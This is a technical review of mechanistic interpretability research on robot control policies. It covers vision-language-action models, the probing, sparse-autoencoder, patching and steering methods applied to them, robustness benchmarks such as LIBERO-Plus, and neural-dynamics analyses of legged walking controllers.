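# Mechanistic interpretability of robot control policies: what has been found inside trained manipulation and locomotion networks

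## Robot policies and the methods for examining them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers try to identify which quantities the network's internal activity represents, in which layers, and which of them the output depends on. They first developed these methods on language models and image classifiers, and have more recently applied them to robots. The network studied in a robot is a policy, a function that maps the robot's inputs (camera images, joint angles, often a written instruction) to its next action.

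An engineer can inspect a conventional robot's kinematics and control law because another engineer wrote them. A learned policy has nothing comparable to inspect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that when such a policy fails, engineers have only the failed behaviour to examine unless they can interpret the network itself.

### The policies

The smallest policies in this literature control walking in legged robots. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning in simulation. The robot tries different movements, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favor those that earn more reward, such as moving forward without falling. The input is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body, and the output is a target for each joint. A feedforward controller computes its output from the current input alone,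 while a recurrent controller also carries an internal state vector from one time step to the next, so its activity can retain information about the last few time steps. These networks are often small enough that a researcher can record the activity of every unit while the robot walks.

Policies for robot arms mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. ACT, a well-known example with 80 million parameters, uses an image-recognition network followed by a transformer, and predicts a chunk of future actions in one pass. It is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one part of the network compresses each demonstration into a small code, and another part learns to rebuild the movement from that code and the camera images. ACT takes no language instructions.

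Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take a language instruction as input. Their designers start with a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations. The pretrained part, called the backbone, is a transformer, a network that splits its input into tokens (such as image patches or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention is the step that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The vector a layer produces for a given input is an activation, and most of the methods below read or change activations.

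Vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ most in how they produce movement. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and emits one token per dimension. π0-FAST also emits tokens, but its tokenizer first compresses a sequence of actions. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, outputs continuous numbers instead of using bins.

The models π0.5, GR00T and SmolVLA use the backbone to process images and words, and a separate module, the action expert, to turn random noise into a smooth chunk of actions. In π0.5, the expert can draw on the backbone at every layer. SmolVLA, a much smaller model with 450 million parameters, alternates between layers that attend to the backbone and layers in which the action tokens attend only to one another. GR00T N1.7 alternates in a similar way over 32 layers. By default, its action module attends to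 the instruction's tokens only in every fourth layer, according to Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*

### One control step of π0.5

π0.5 turns up in most of the recent studies, so it is worth following from input to movement. The company Physical Intelligence introduced it in *π₀.₅* (2025), by Black, Brown and colleagues, and tested it on wheeled robots with two arms.

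Suppose someone asks such a robot to put away the dishes. A vision encoder turns the camera images into patch tokens. The software converts the request into text tokens, and does the same with the joint positions after rounding them to discrete values. All these tokens pass through the 18-layer backbone, which has about 2 billion parameters, and each token can attend to every other. The full model first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then bases the movement on that subtask instead of the original request. The open weights lack this step, which Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* page lists among the components that were never released. A study of the open model therefore gives the instruction directly to the part that generates movement.

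That part is the action expert, which also has 18 layers but is half as wide, with 300 million parameters. It starts from 50 tokens of pure noise, one for each future action. At every layer, these tokens attend to one another and to the backbone's tokens, but the backbone's tokens do not attend to them, so information flows only from the backbone to the expert. The expert outputs a direction in which to shift the noisy chunk. The software takes a small step in that direction and runs the expert again on the result. Ten such steps produce 50 usable actions. The robot receives 50 targets a second, so a full chunk covers one second of motion. Simple feedback controllers push the joints towards each target.

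The training method behind this is flow matching. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi, $x_1$ is a chunk of actions from a demonstration, $x_0$ is random noise, $o$ is the information from the backbone, and $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the mixture $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ has moved from noise to action. The expert $v_\theta$ learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\right].$$

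In words: given a half-noisy chunk, predict the straight line that leads from the noise to the demonstrated movement. At run time the software follows the predicted line in ten steps, each time replacing $x$ with $x+0.1\,v_\theta$. (Anyone who goes back to the paper on the predecessor model, *π₀* (2024), will find the target printed as noise minus action. That sign does not fit the paper's own update rule, which runs from noise to action.)

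This design gives researchers many activations to examine. The backbone's activations stay fixed during the ten passes, so the software can store and reuse them. The expert computes new activations on each pass. With 18 layers, 50 action positions and 10 passes, it produces 9,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers for one second of movement.

### Reading and changing activations

The simplest way to study activations is to record them and look for patterns, as neuroscientists do with brain cells. Recording shows what information is present in the network, but not whether the policy uses it. Testing that requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes.

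A linear probe makes the reading precise. Take the height of the gripper above the table. The researcher runs the policy on recorded trajectories, stores the activation $x$ at some layer for each moment, pairs it with the true height $\xi$, and fits weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{\xi}=W^{\top}x+b$$

comes as close as possible to $\xi$. If the fitted probe also predicts the height on trajectories that it was not fitted on, then the layer contains the height in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fit probes of this kind to activations averaged over all tokens, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) applies the technique to π0.5 in order to monitor the robot while it runs.

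A probe's good score does not establish that the policy computes or uses the variable being recovered. Joint angles are among the inputs of most policies, so a probe that recovers them may have found little more than a copy of the input. A probe could also recover the colour of the tablecloth from a policy whose movements never depend on it.

Probes only find what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, goes through the activations without a list of concepts. It is a second, small network that has to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. In a common version the equations are

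$$f=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Grant and colleagues use $k=64$ and a dictionary four or eight times as large as the activation. For an activation of 1,024 numbers that means 4,096 or 8,192 entries, of which 64 are active at any moment. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in activation space. If one of them becomes active whenever the gripper closes on something, a researcher who watches the matching video clips may label it "grasp". The label comes after the fact, and Buurmeijer and colleagues count this as a drawback next to probes, which they can score against a known quantity. A feature with a convincing label is still only evidence of presence until someone switches it off or turns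 it up.

Activation patching tests for use. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, say the same kitchen scene with the instructions "pick up the left plate" and "pick up the right plate". Call the first clean and the second corrupted. The researcher runs the policy on both, stores the activations, then runs the corrupted input again while replacing the activation at layer $\ell$ with the one from the clean run. With $\mathcal{M}$ as some score of the output, the effect is

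$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell)=\mathcal{M}(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}})-\mathcal{M}(a_\ell^{\mathrm{corrupt}}).$$

If this one replacement turns the arm back towards the left plate, the layer carries information about the side, and the movement depends on that information. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their experiments establish whether and where the instruction influences the action, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

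Grant and colleagues extend the method to a whole rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. They record the policy's activations during a successful rollout, then write them into the policy at every timestep while the robot faces another scene. This technique, called activation injection, replaces everything a layer holds, so it can show that the layer controls the movement but not which part of its content does so.

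Each patch costs an extra run of the network for every layer and position of interest. Attribution patching replaces those runs with one calculation of gradients, that is, of how sensitively the score responds to a tiny change in each number of the activation:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}-a_\ell^{\mathrm{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\mathrm{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass then give estimates for all layers. The estimates are good when the score changes almost linearly between the two activations. Wulff and Cangelosi found that they matched the exact method well in GR00T N1.7 but poorly in π0.5.

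Steering changes activations in order to change behaviour. One way is to add a fixed direction, for example that of an SAE feature; another is to hold chosen neurons at a set value. Buurmeijer and colleagues compute the smallest change that satisfies a probe. If the probe's reading $\hat{\xi}$ lies above an upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add to every token the vector

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

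with a matching formula for a lower limit, and they add nothing while the reading is in range. Suppose that the probe reads a gripper height of 30 centimetres and the limit is 25. The formula then shifts the activation just far enough for the probe to read 25. Whether the arm comes down as well is for the experiment to show, since a direction that predicts a quantity need not be one that controls it. If the arm does come down, the direction has a causal effect. That still falls short of proving that the policy relies on this direction when nobody interferes, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a network. Comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions is the usual safeguard.

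### Where the language-model toolkit stops fitting

Nearly all of these methods came from work on language models, and some of what made their results easy to interpret there is missing in a robot policy. A language model ends in an unembedding matrix, which converts the last vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see which words score highest. This technique is called the logit lens, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reviews it alongside probing, patching and SAEs as a standard technique for models that handle images and text. A VLA's backbone still has a vocabulary, so its neurons can sometimes be matched with words. But the action expert of π0.5 outputs joint and gripper targets, so its output layer can't be used to translate its vectors into words.

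*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the interpretability toolkit relies on properties that text transformers happen to have, including a single residual stream, one unembedding matrix, uniform layers, one forward pass per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. The guide gives a caution for each of seven such properties. It also sorts VLAs into seven types of architecture and finds that each type lacks between two and six of the properties. The main risk it identifies is that the tools still return plausible numbers, with no visible sign that their meaning has changed.

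π0.5 has two residual streams of different widths that meet only through attention, so "the activation at layer 10" could refer to either. In GR00T N1.7, only some layers have access to the instruction. Researchers patching an action expert have to specify which denoising passes they patch, and patching the first pass, when the chunk is almost pure noise, may have quite different effects from patching the last. A single VLA also mixes tokens for images, words, joint readings and actions. Buurmeijer and colleagues average over all of them, assuming that this preserves most of the relevant information, as it commonly does in language models, but Grant and colleagues found that averaging over action tokens can destroy an SAE's usefulness in π0.5.

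The right output is harder to define for a robot policy than for a language model. To test whether a language model knows the capital of France, a researcher can check the probability of one word, but a robot can pick up a cup along many paths. Wulff and Cangelosi score their patches by how far the predicted motion departs from one recorded demonstration. This is convenient, but a patch could increase that error without stopping the robot from picking up the cup. A small error can also lead to failure, because a robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next camera image. A deviation of a few millimetres may bring the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next action is worse, and the errors may grow until the robot misses the cup, although the policy may instead correct the deviation a moment later.

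An effect on a single predicted action chunk is a different kind of evidence from an effect on a complete rollout. Wulff and Cangelosi drew 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and examined the model's predictions for them, without moving a robot. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* lists the resources needed for rollouts as one of the main obstacles to applying interpretability methods to robot policies. On a physical arm, a person has to put the objects back after every attempt, so experiments are limited to dozens of rollouts.

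### LIBERO, DROID and the problem of brittle policies

Much of the simulated testing takes place in LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects on a table or in a kitchen. It has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. The spatial suite varies the objects' positions, the object suite varies which object the arm must move, the goal suite varies the task within the same scene, and the long suite uses tasks with several steps. The goal suite is the most important for studying language, because the image alone does not determine which of the ten tasks to perform. The main real-world counterpart is DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on a Franka arm, with a hardware setup that other laboratories can copy. Three of the earlier interpretability studies that Grant and colleagues survey ran tests on DROID hardware.

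On LIBERO's standard tests, VLAs fine-tuned on its demonstrations often succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such models perform when one condition changes at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise, or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models tested.

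| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
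| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose reduce success the most. A wrist camera helps considerably, and Fei and colleagues tested why by blacking out images. Success fell to almost zero when they blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist view.

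The layout column combines two changes that had different effects. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several of the models, but moving the target object greatly reduced their performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the object stood in training more than what it was. Grant and colleagues describe a fine-tuned policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which small displacements reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached 38% at best.

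Rewording may have had only a mild effect because OpenVLA-OFT makes little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the policy did about as well as before on the object suite and got clearly worse only on the long one. When they named a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

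Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model that learns to predict future observations as well as actions. That model scores 96.2% with altered starting poses, so sensitivity to starting pose is not inherent in learned policies, but it still has trouble with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene. Another recent design, in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), scores only 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% under changes of starting pose.

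Training data also matters. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 104 locations, along with data from other robots and the web. In mock homes that were new to it, the model performed about as well as a version trained on data from those homes. Many of the policies that researchers have examined were fine-tuned on LIBERO's far narrower demonstrations, and some of the findings may result from that fine-tuning.

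Success rates alone cannot show what such a policy has learned. In the demonstrations, the soup can is in its usual place on the table, so a policy that locates the can and one that reaches for a memorized spot make the same movement. Moving the can makes the two behave differently, but a policy could also fail that test because its vision is poor or because it locates the can but cannot plan a new path to it. Distinguishing these causes requires examining what the activations contain and what changing them does.

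## Recordings of neural activity in walking controllers

Walking controllers are small enough to record in full, and the movement they produce repeats about twice a second, so a few minutes of simulation yield hundreds of comparable strides. The methods for analyzing these recordings come from neuroscience. Researchers who study movement in monkeys record many motor cortex neurons at once and treat their joint activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the animal moves, the point traces a path whose shape they study. They can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, but in a simulated robot's controller they can record every unit and set any of them to a chosen value.

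A rhythm in these recordings is not enough to show that the network generates the walking rhythm, because the joint sensors also pass the rhythm of the moving legs to the network. In some hand-designed controllers, the source is known from the design. *NeuroVis* describes one for a six-legged robot in which a pair of neurons, a central pattern generator, produces the basic leg rhythm without sensory feedback. Learned controllers have no such pair built in, so researchers have to find out whether training has created an equivalent.

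### Fixed points in a robust and a fragile controller

*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studies recurrent controllers for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. The network receives the body's velocity and orientation, the joint angles and speeds, and the velocity that the user commands. Two ordinary layers process these inputs and pass the result to an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 units. Each unit has a cell state, which serves as longer-term memory, and a hidden state, which feeds the output layer, so the recurrent state consists of 256 numbers. The network outputs 12 motor torques every 20 milliseconds.

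The main comparison is between two such controllers, one trained by tracing errors back through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) and the other through only 4 (80 milliseconds). Both were trained with random pushes of up to 0.23 times body weight in each direction. Rush and colleagues then pushed the walking robots sideways much harder, testing 100 robots at each strength and duration. The 16-step controller, which they call robust, reliably recovered from pushes of 3 to 3.5 times body weight, depending on the direction. The 4-step controller, which they call fragile, reliably recovered from pushes of 1.5 to 2.5 times body weight. A controller with no recurrent state did better than the fragile one, so robustness doesn't require memory.

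To see what the recurrent part does when left alone, they looked for its fixed points. Let $h_t$ be the recurrent state at step $t$ and $F$ the function that turns it into the next state while the input stays constant. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that reproduces itself, $F(h^*)=h^*$. A small deviation $\delta_t$ from it changes approximately according to

$$\delta_{t+1}=J\,\delta_t,\qquad J=\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right|_{h^*}.$$

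The eigenvalues of the matrix $J$ determine whether the deviation shrinks or grows. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.9, it shrinks to about a third of its size in ten steps, which is a fifth of a second. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its size in the same time. Complex eigenvalues make the deviation rotate as it shrinks or grows. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states settle into it. A saddle point attracts along some directions and repels along at least one other. Rush and colleagues found the fixed points by starting from many random states and using gradient descent to move towards states that barely change.

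The robust controller had three fixed points, all inside the loop that the state traces during walking. Two were attractors, and the third was a saddle point between them whose single unstable direction points towards them. The fragile controller had seven fixed points, of which two were attractors, one was marginally stable and four were saddle points. Its attractors lay farther from the centre of the walking loop. When commanded to stand still, the robust robots balanced without moving their feet, while the fragile ones kept stepping in place.

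Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the more complicated arrangement of fixed points. Their evidence is a correlation across two trained networks that also differ in their training settings. No one tested whether removing a saddle point would stop the stepping, and a second fragile network might have had a different number of fixed points.

The analysis also gives some evidence that the robust controller's rhythm depends on sensory input. When Rush and colleagues started its recurrent state near a fixed point and cut the sensory input, the state spiralled into one of the attractors and stayed there, whereas a built-in oscillator would have kept cycling. They only tried starting points close to the fixed points, so a self-sustaining loop could still exist elsewhere. The fragile controller may generate its own rhythm, since they describe it as stepping in place with all sensory input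 at zero. It is unclear from the description whether they held the inputs at zero or the inputs were merely small because the robot was standing.

### Nudging and freezing the recurrent state

In the same study, Rush and colleagues also changed the state of a walking robot's network. Changing the state's 256 numbers one at a time would be slow, so they first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which recorded activity varies most. In the plane of the first two components, the state traces an ellipse once per gait cycle. The researchers then shifted the state along chosen components while the robot walked at 2 metres per second.

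Shifting the state along the first component had a lasting effect when the shift pointed along the state's direction of travel. The state returned to its usual loop in less than half a gait cycle, but both it and the gait were then ahead of or behind where they would have been. When the same shift pointed across the direction of travel, it faded without disturbing the gait. A shift along the fourth component had almost no effect.

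Neuroscientists have considered three accounts of how motor networks resist disturbance. The activity may spread over many dimensions, it may follow rules within a few dimensions, or the network may actively return to one fixed path. A study of monkeys that used similar perturbations favoured the second account, and Rush and colleagues conclude that their controller works the same way. Because they intervened, the result shows that the recurrent state affects step timing. But the evidence comes from three trials on one network. The shift also changes the torques and therefore the position of the legs, so the new timing could persist in the body as well as in the network.

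In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Rush and colleagues also report that the fragile robots kept walking when the recurrent state was set to zero. They interpret this as a sign of weak recurrence and a stronger reliance on sensory input, but give no numbers for the result. Their later work casts doubt on the contrast between fragile and robust controllers.

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) trained four controllers with the same architecture, on flat ground or mixed terrain and with or without random pushes. The controller trained with both mixed terrain and pushes was the most robust. Averaged over the gait cycle, it recovered from 54.1% of sideways pushes of 3.5 times body weight, compared with 3.6% for the controller trained on mixed terrain alone and none for the other two. The most robust controller recovered by throwing the right hind leg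 far out to the side and landing with a wide stance.

They then froze units, holding each one at its average value over the gait cycle. With the entire recurrent state frozen, the robot still walked, though more slowly, at 1.6 metres per second. This appears to be the most robust controller, so the ability to walk without a working recurrent state is not peculiar to fragile ones. (The two experiments are not quite the same. Freezing at the average puts the state in the middle of its usual loop, while zero may be a state that the network never visits.)

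This is the best evidence on the origin of the rhythm. With every recurrent unit held constant, the network cannot oscillate on its own, so the remaining rhythm must come in through the sensors. The joint sensors measure the legs' movement, and the feedforward path turns those readings into the next torques. The experiment shows that this route is sufficient for walking. The intact network may still generate some of the rhythm itself, and the drop in speed suggests that the recurrent state normally contributes to walking.

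Its contribution is much clearer when the robot has to recover from a push. Rush and colleagues repeatedly applied the same push, 3.5 times body weight for 80 milliseconds, just as the left front and right hind feet landed. The intact controller always recovered. The table shows how often it recovered with various signals held constant.

| Signal held constant | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
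| Turning rate of the body | 100% |
| Forward velocity | 78% |
| Depth readings of the ground | 60% |
| Roll angle | 55% |
| Roll rate | 12% |
| Sideways velocity | 0% |
| Joint angles | 0% |
| Four hidden-state units | 42% |
| Seven cell-state units | 3% |

They found the four hidden-state units by multiplying each unit's activity by the gradient of the right hind hip's torque to calculate how strongly the unit affected that torque. This method failed for the cell states, so they used random sampling instead. They ran 400 trials in parallel, each with a different random set of eight units frozen, and repeated them with eight more units added to each set until all 128 were frozen. Seven units were frozen in failed recoveries far more often than the rest. Freezing only those seven prevented almost all recoveries, whereas random freezing had an effect that large only when it covered nearly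 all the cell states. The gradient method had identified only two of the seven. The other five matter for recovery but don't drive the hip movement the researchers had chosen to study, so searching only for the causes of that movement would have missed them.

Freezing the controller's measured forward velocity at zero made the robot accelerate until it fell over. The network behaves much as though it compares its commanded and measured speeds, although nobody programmed it to do so.

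### Tangling and the comparison with animals

The frozen-state experiment can be set beside a measure that neuroscientists use to distinguish networks that follow their own dynamics from those that mostly respond to input. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, applied this measure, trajectory tangling, to the same type of ANYmal controller. For a state $x_t$ with rate of change $\dot{x}_t$, it is

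$$Q(t)=\max_{t'}\frac{\lVert\dot{x}_t-\dot{x}_{t'}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_t-x_{t'}\rVert^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the variance of $x$ and prevents division by zero. The value is high when the state passes through nearly the same place at two moments but leaves in different directions.

When a point moves around a circle of radius 1 at a steady pace, $x=(\cos t,\sin t)$, its direction is nearly the same at nearby positions, and $Q$ stays just below 1. A point on a figure of eight, $x=(\sin t,\sin 2t)$, passes through the centre twice per cycle in different directions, and there $Q$ reaches 40. A network driven only by its own state could not trace the figure of eight, because the same state would have to lead to two different next states. A network with some outside input could, but small amounts of noise near the crossing might send it down the wrong branch. Muscle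 activity is controlled from outside the muscles, so its path can cross itself freely.

In monkeys that turned a hand pedal forwards and backwards, Russo and colleagues found low tangling in the motor cortex and high tangling in the muscles. Similarly, when the robot walked forwards, the LSTM's cell states traced a smooth, nearly circular loop, while the 12 torques traced a figure of eight with two sharp turns and had higher tangling. Rush and colleagues also compared opposite movements (forwards and backwards, left and right, turning left and right), using 100 simulated robots for each. The loops for opposite movements were well separated in the recurrent layer but overlapped in the torques.

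The resemblance to monkeys is incomplete. When a monkey pedals in the opposite direction, the path of its muscle activity reverses, but its motor cortex activity keeps rotating in the same direction. In the robot, both the recurrent layer's activity and the torques reversed. The recurrent layer still avoided tangling because its two loops were in different places, so it had the same low score with a different geometry. Part of the difference between layers may also come from their size, since a path can avoid itself more easily in 128 dimensions than in 12.

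The recurrent loop also changed with speed. Across seven commanded speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, it kept its shape but stretched, and the gait sped up from about 1.8 to 2.3 cycles per second. To show the separation between speeds more clearly, Rush and colleagues searched for a speed axis. They averaged the activity at each speed, placed the seven averages in the rows of a matrix $X$, and chose the unit vector $d$ that maximises $\lVert Xd\rVert$. They restricted the search to principal components 3 to 12 so that the new axis would be perpendicular to the plane of the loop. Plotted along this axis, the seven loops form a stack ordered by speed, as earlier work had found in monkeys.

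The procedure picks the combination of ten dimensions that best separates the averages, so some separation was bound to appear. The network also receives the commanded speed as an input, so finding that speed in the activity is unsurprising. Rush and colleagues did not shift the state along the speed axis to see whether the robot sped up. The tangling results are also correlational. They are consistent with the recurrent layer having its own orderly dynamics, but they can't show that walking depends on those dynamics, and the frozen controller walked without them.

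In the monkey comparison, the robot and the animals performed different tasks. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and DeepMind removed that difference in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019) by building a simulated rat and training a network to control its body in several tasks. According to an IEEE Spectrum report, *Can we study AI the same way we study lab rats?*, Aldarondo was struck that the network's activity changed more slowly than it would if it directly controlled muscle forces and limb movements. He took this to mean that the network represents whole behaviours such as running and spinning. The network also seemed to reuse some of these representations between tasks. In some experiments, Merel and colleagues intervened by inactivating units or replacing the network's state with one from another behaviour, but they did not study resistance to pushes.

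In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train the simulated rat to copy the recorded movements of real, freely moving rats, so that they could compare the network's activity with that of a real brain during the same movement. The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the rats' motor cortex and striatum (a deeper region involved in movement) better than any measured feature of the movement did. This matters because two systems that produce the same steps will share a rhythm whatever their inner workings, so a prediction no better than one based on the rat's joint angles would have revealed nothing about the brain.

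A year later, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) explained in *Author Correction* that a software bug had dropped some of the recorded spikes and led their quality filters to exclude usable neurons. The corrected data cover 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The effects remained about the same size, and the conclusions did not change. The results are still correlations between the network and the rats' brains, and another network trained to make the same movements might predict the rats' neurons equally well with a different internal mechanism.

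### Single neurons and the phases of a stride

All the path-based methods describe a population of units and reveal little about any single unit. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead examines what individual neurons respond to. One of its test cases is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

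Wang and colleagues recorded each neuron's activity together with the true state of the body, and fitted a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the state. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the back thigh's angle is below some value and then whether the front shin is moving faster than another. Each route through the tree is a short logical description of a situation in which the neuron has a typical level of activity. Because a deployed robot may not have access to the true state, they then trained a classifier to infer the route from the neuron's activity.

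Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with two neurons from a neural circuit policy, a compact recurrent design. Neuron 7's activity rises and falls with the stride. Its decision tree separates stance from flight using the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin, and further branches identify lift-off and touchdown. Neuron 3 is most active when something goes wrong, such as when a foot lands too early and the runner trips or flips forwards. They suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

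To compare whole networks, they scored how well each one assigns different behaviours to different neurons, a property called disentanglement. Their most informative score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the robot is in a given situation. For the $k$-th of the $K$ situations that the trees describe, let $U_k$ be the uncertainty to begin with, $A_k$ the mutual information of the most informative neuron, and $B_k$ that of the runner-up. Leaving out a correction for situations that overlap, the gap is the average

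$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{A_k-B_k}{U_k}.$$

The score is high if the best neuron for each situation is clearly better than the second best. Two further scores measure how much a neuron's activity varies within one situation and whether each neuron is informative about only one situation (modularity).

On HalfCheetah, with five training runs per architecture, the neural circuit policy had the highest gap at 0.216, against 0.182 for a plain feedforward network and 0.145 for an LSTM. The LSTM's neurons responded almost as consistently within each situation as those of the neural circuit policy, but it was harder to tell the situations apart using any single neuron. Networks with higher gaps also tended to have shorter and simpler trees, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues take simple trees as a sign that people would find a network easier to understand,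 based on an earlier study of human readers.

The scores are partly circular. No list of a runner's true behaviours exists, so the situations come from trees fitted to the same neurons being scored. The neuron labels also rest only on correlation. Wang and colleagues did not silence neuron 3 to check whether the runner tripped more often, whereas Rush and colleagues did run this kind of test on their seven units. A tree also cannot show where neuron 7's rhythm comes from, because joint angles would predict its activity whether the sensors drove the neuron or the neuron drove the joints.

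### Sensitivity in swing and stance

A robot's movements may depend more on a given sensor at some points in a stride than at others, because a leg in stance supports the body while a leg in swing has to reach the next foothold. Knowing what a unit responds to does not show how strong this dependence is. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) measured it in feedforward controllers, mostly for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. These networks have no recurrent state, so they cannot carry a rhythm internally from one time step to the next.

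Their starting point is the network's Jacobian, $J(x)=\partial\mu(x)/\partial x$, where $x$ is the input and $\mu(x)$ the average action. (This matrix describes how actions respond to observations, unlike the matrix in the fixed-point analysis, which describes how a recurrent state responds to itself.) For Spot on flat ground it has 12 rows, one per joint, and 48 columns, one per input. Tommaselli and colleagues average it over a group of states and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the result, which measure how strongly the actions respond along each of up to 12 independent directions. With $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

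$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 12 if the response is equally strong in all 12 directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Values in between give a rough count of the directions in which the controller responds.

They computed the effective rank separately for moments with at most one foot on the ground (swing-dominant) and moments with three or four feet down (stance-dominant), leaving out moments with two. They compared plain feedforward networks with SimBa, an architecture that adds normalisation and residual connections, training 15 controllers of each type. SimBa's effective rank averaged 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, while the difference for plain networks was 0.11. Every SimBa controller had a larger difference than every plain one. Over all states, the two types had almost the same effective rank, at 9.77 and 9.85. This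 global value pools both phases, so a controller whose response is broad in one phase and narrow in the other can get the same score as one whose response is similar in both.

It is less certain how much this difference means, partly because it depends on how the inputs are scaled. Tommaselli and colleagues scale each input by its typical variation. With raw inputs, the averages become 0.30 and −0.08, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. They also trained some controllers with twice as many optimisation passes over each batch of data, which is known to damage learning. The plain networks then also developed a larger difference between swing and stance, but did not earn more reward for their gait. This comparison changes the training procedure and does not intervene on the network's activations, but it shows that a large phase difference does not guarantee a good controller.

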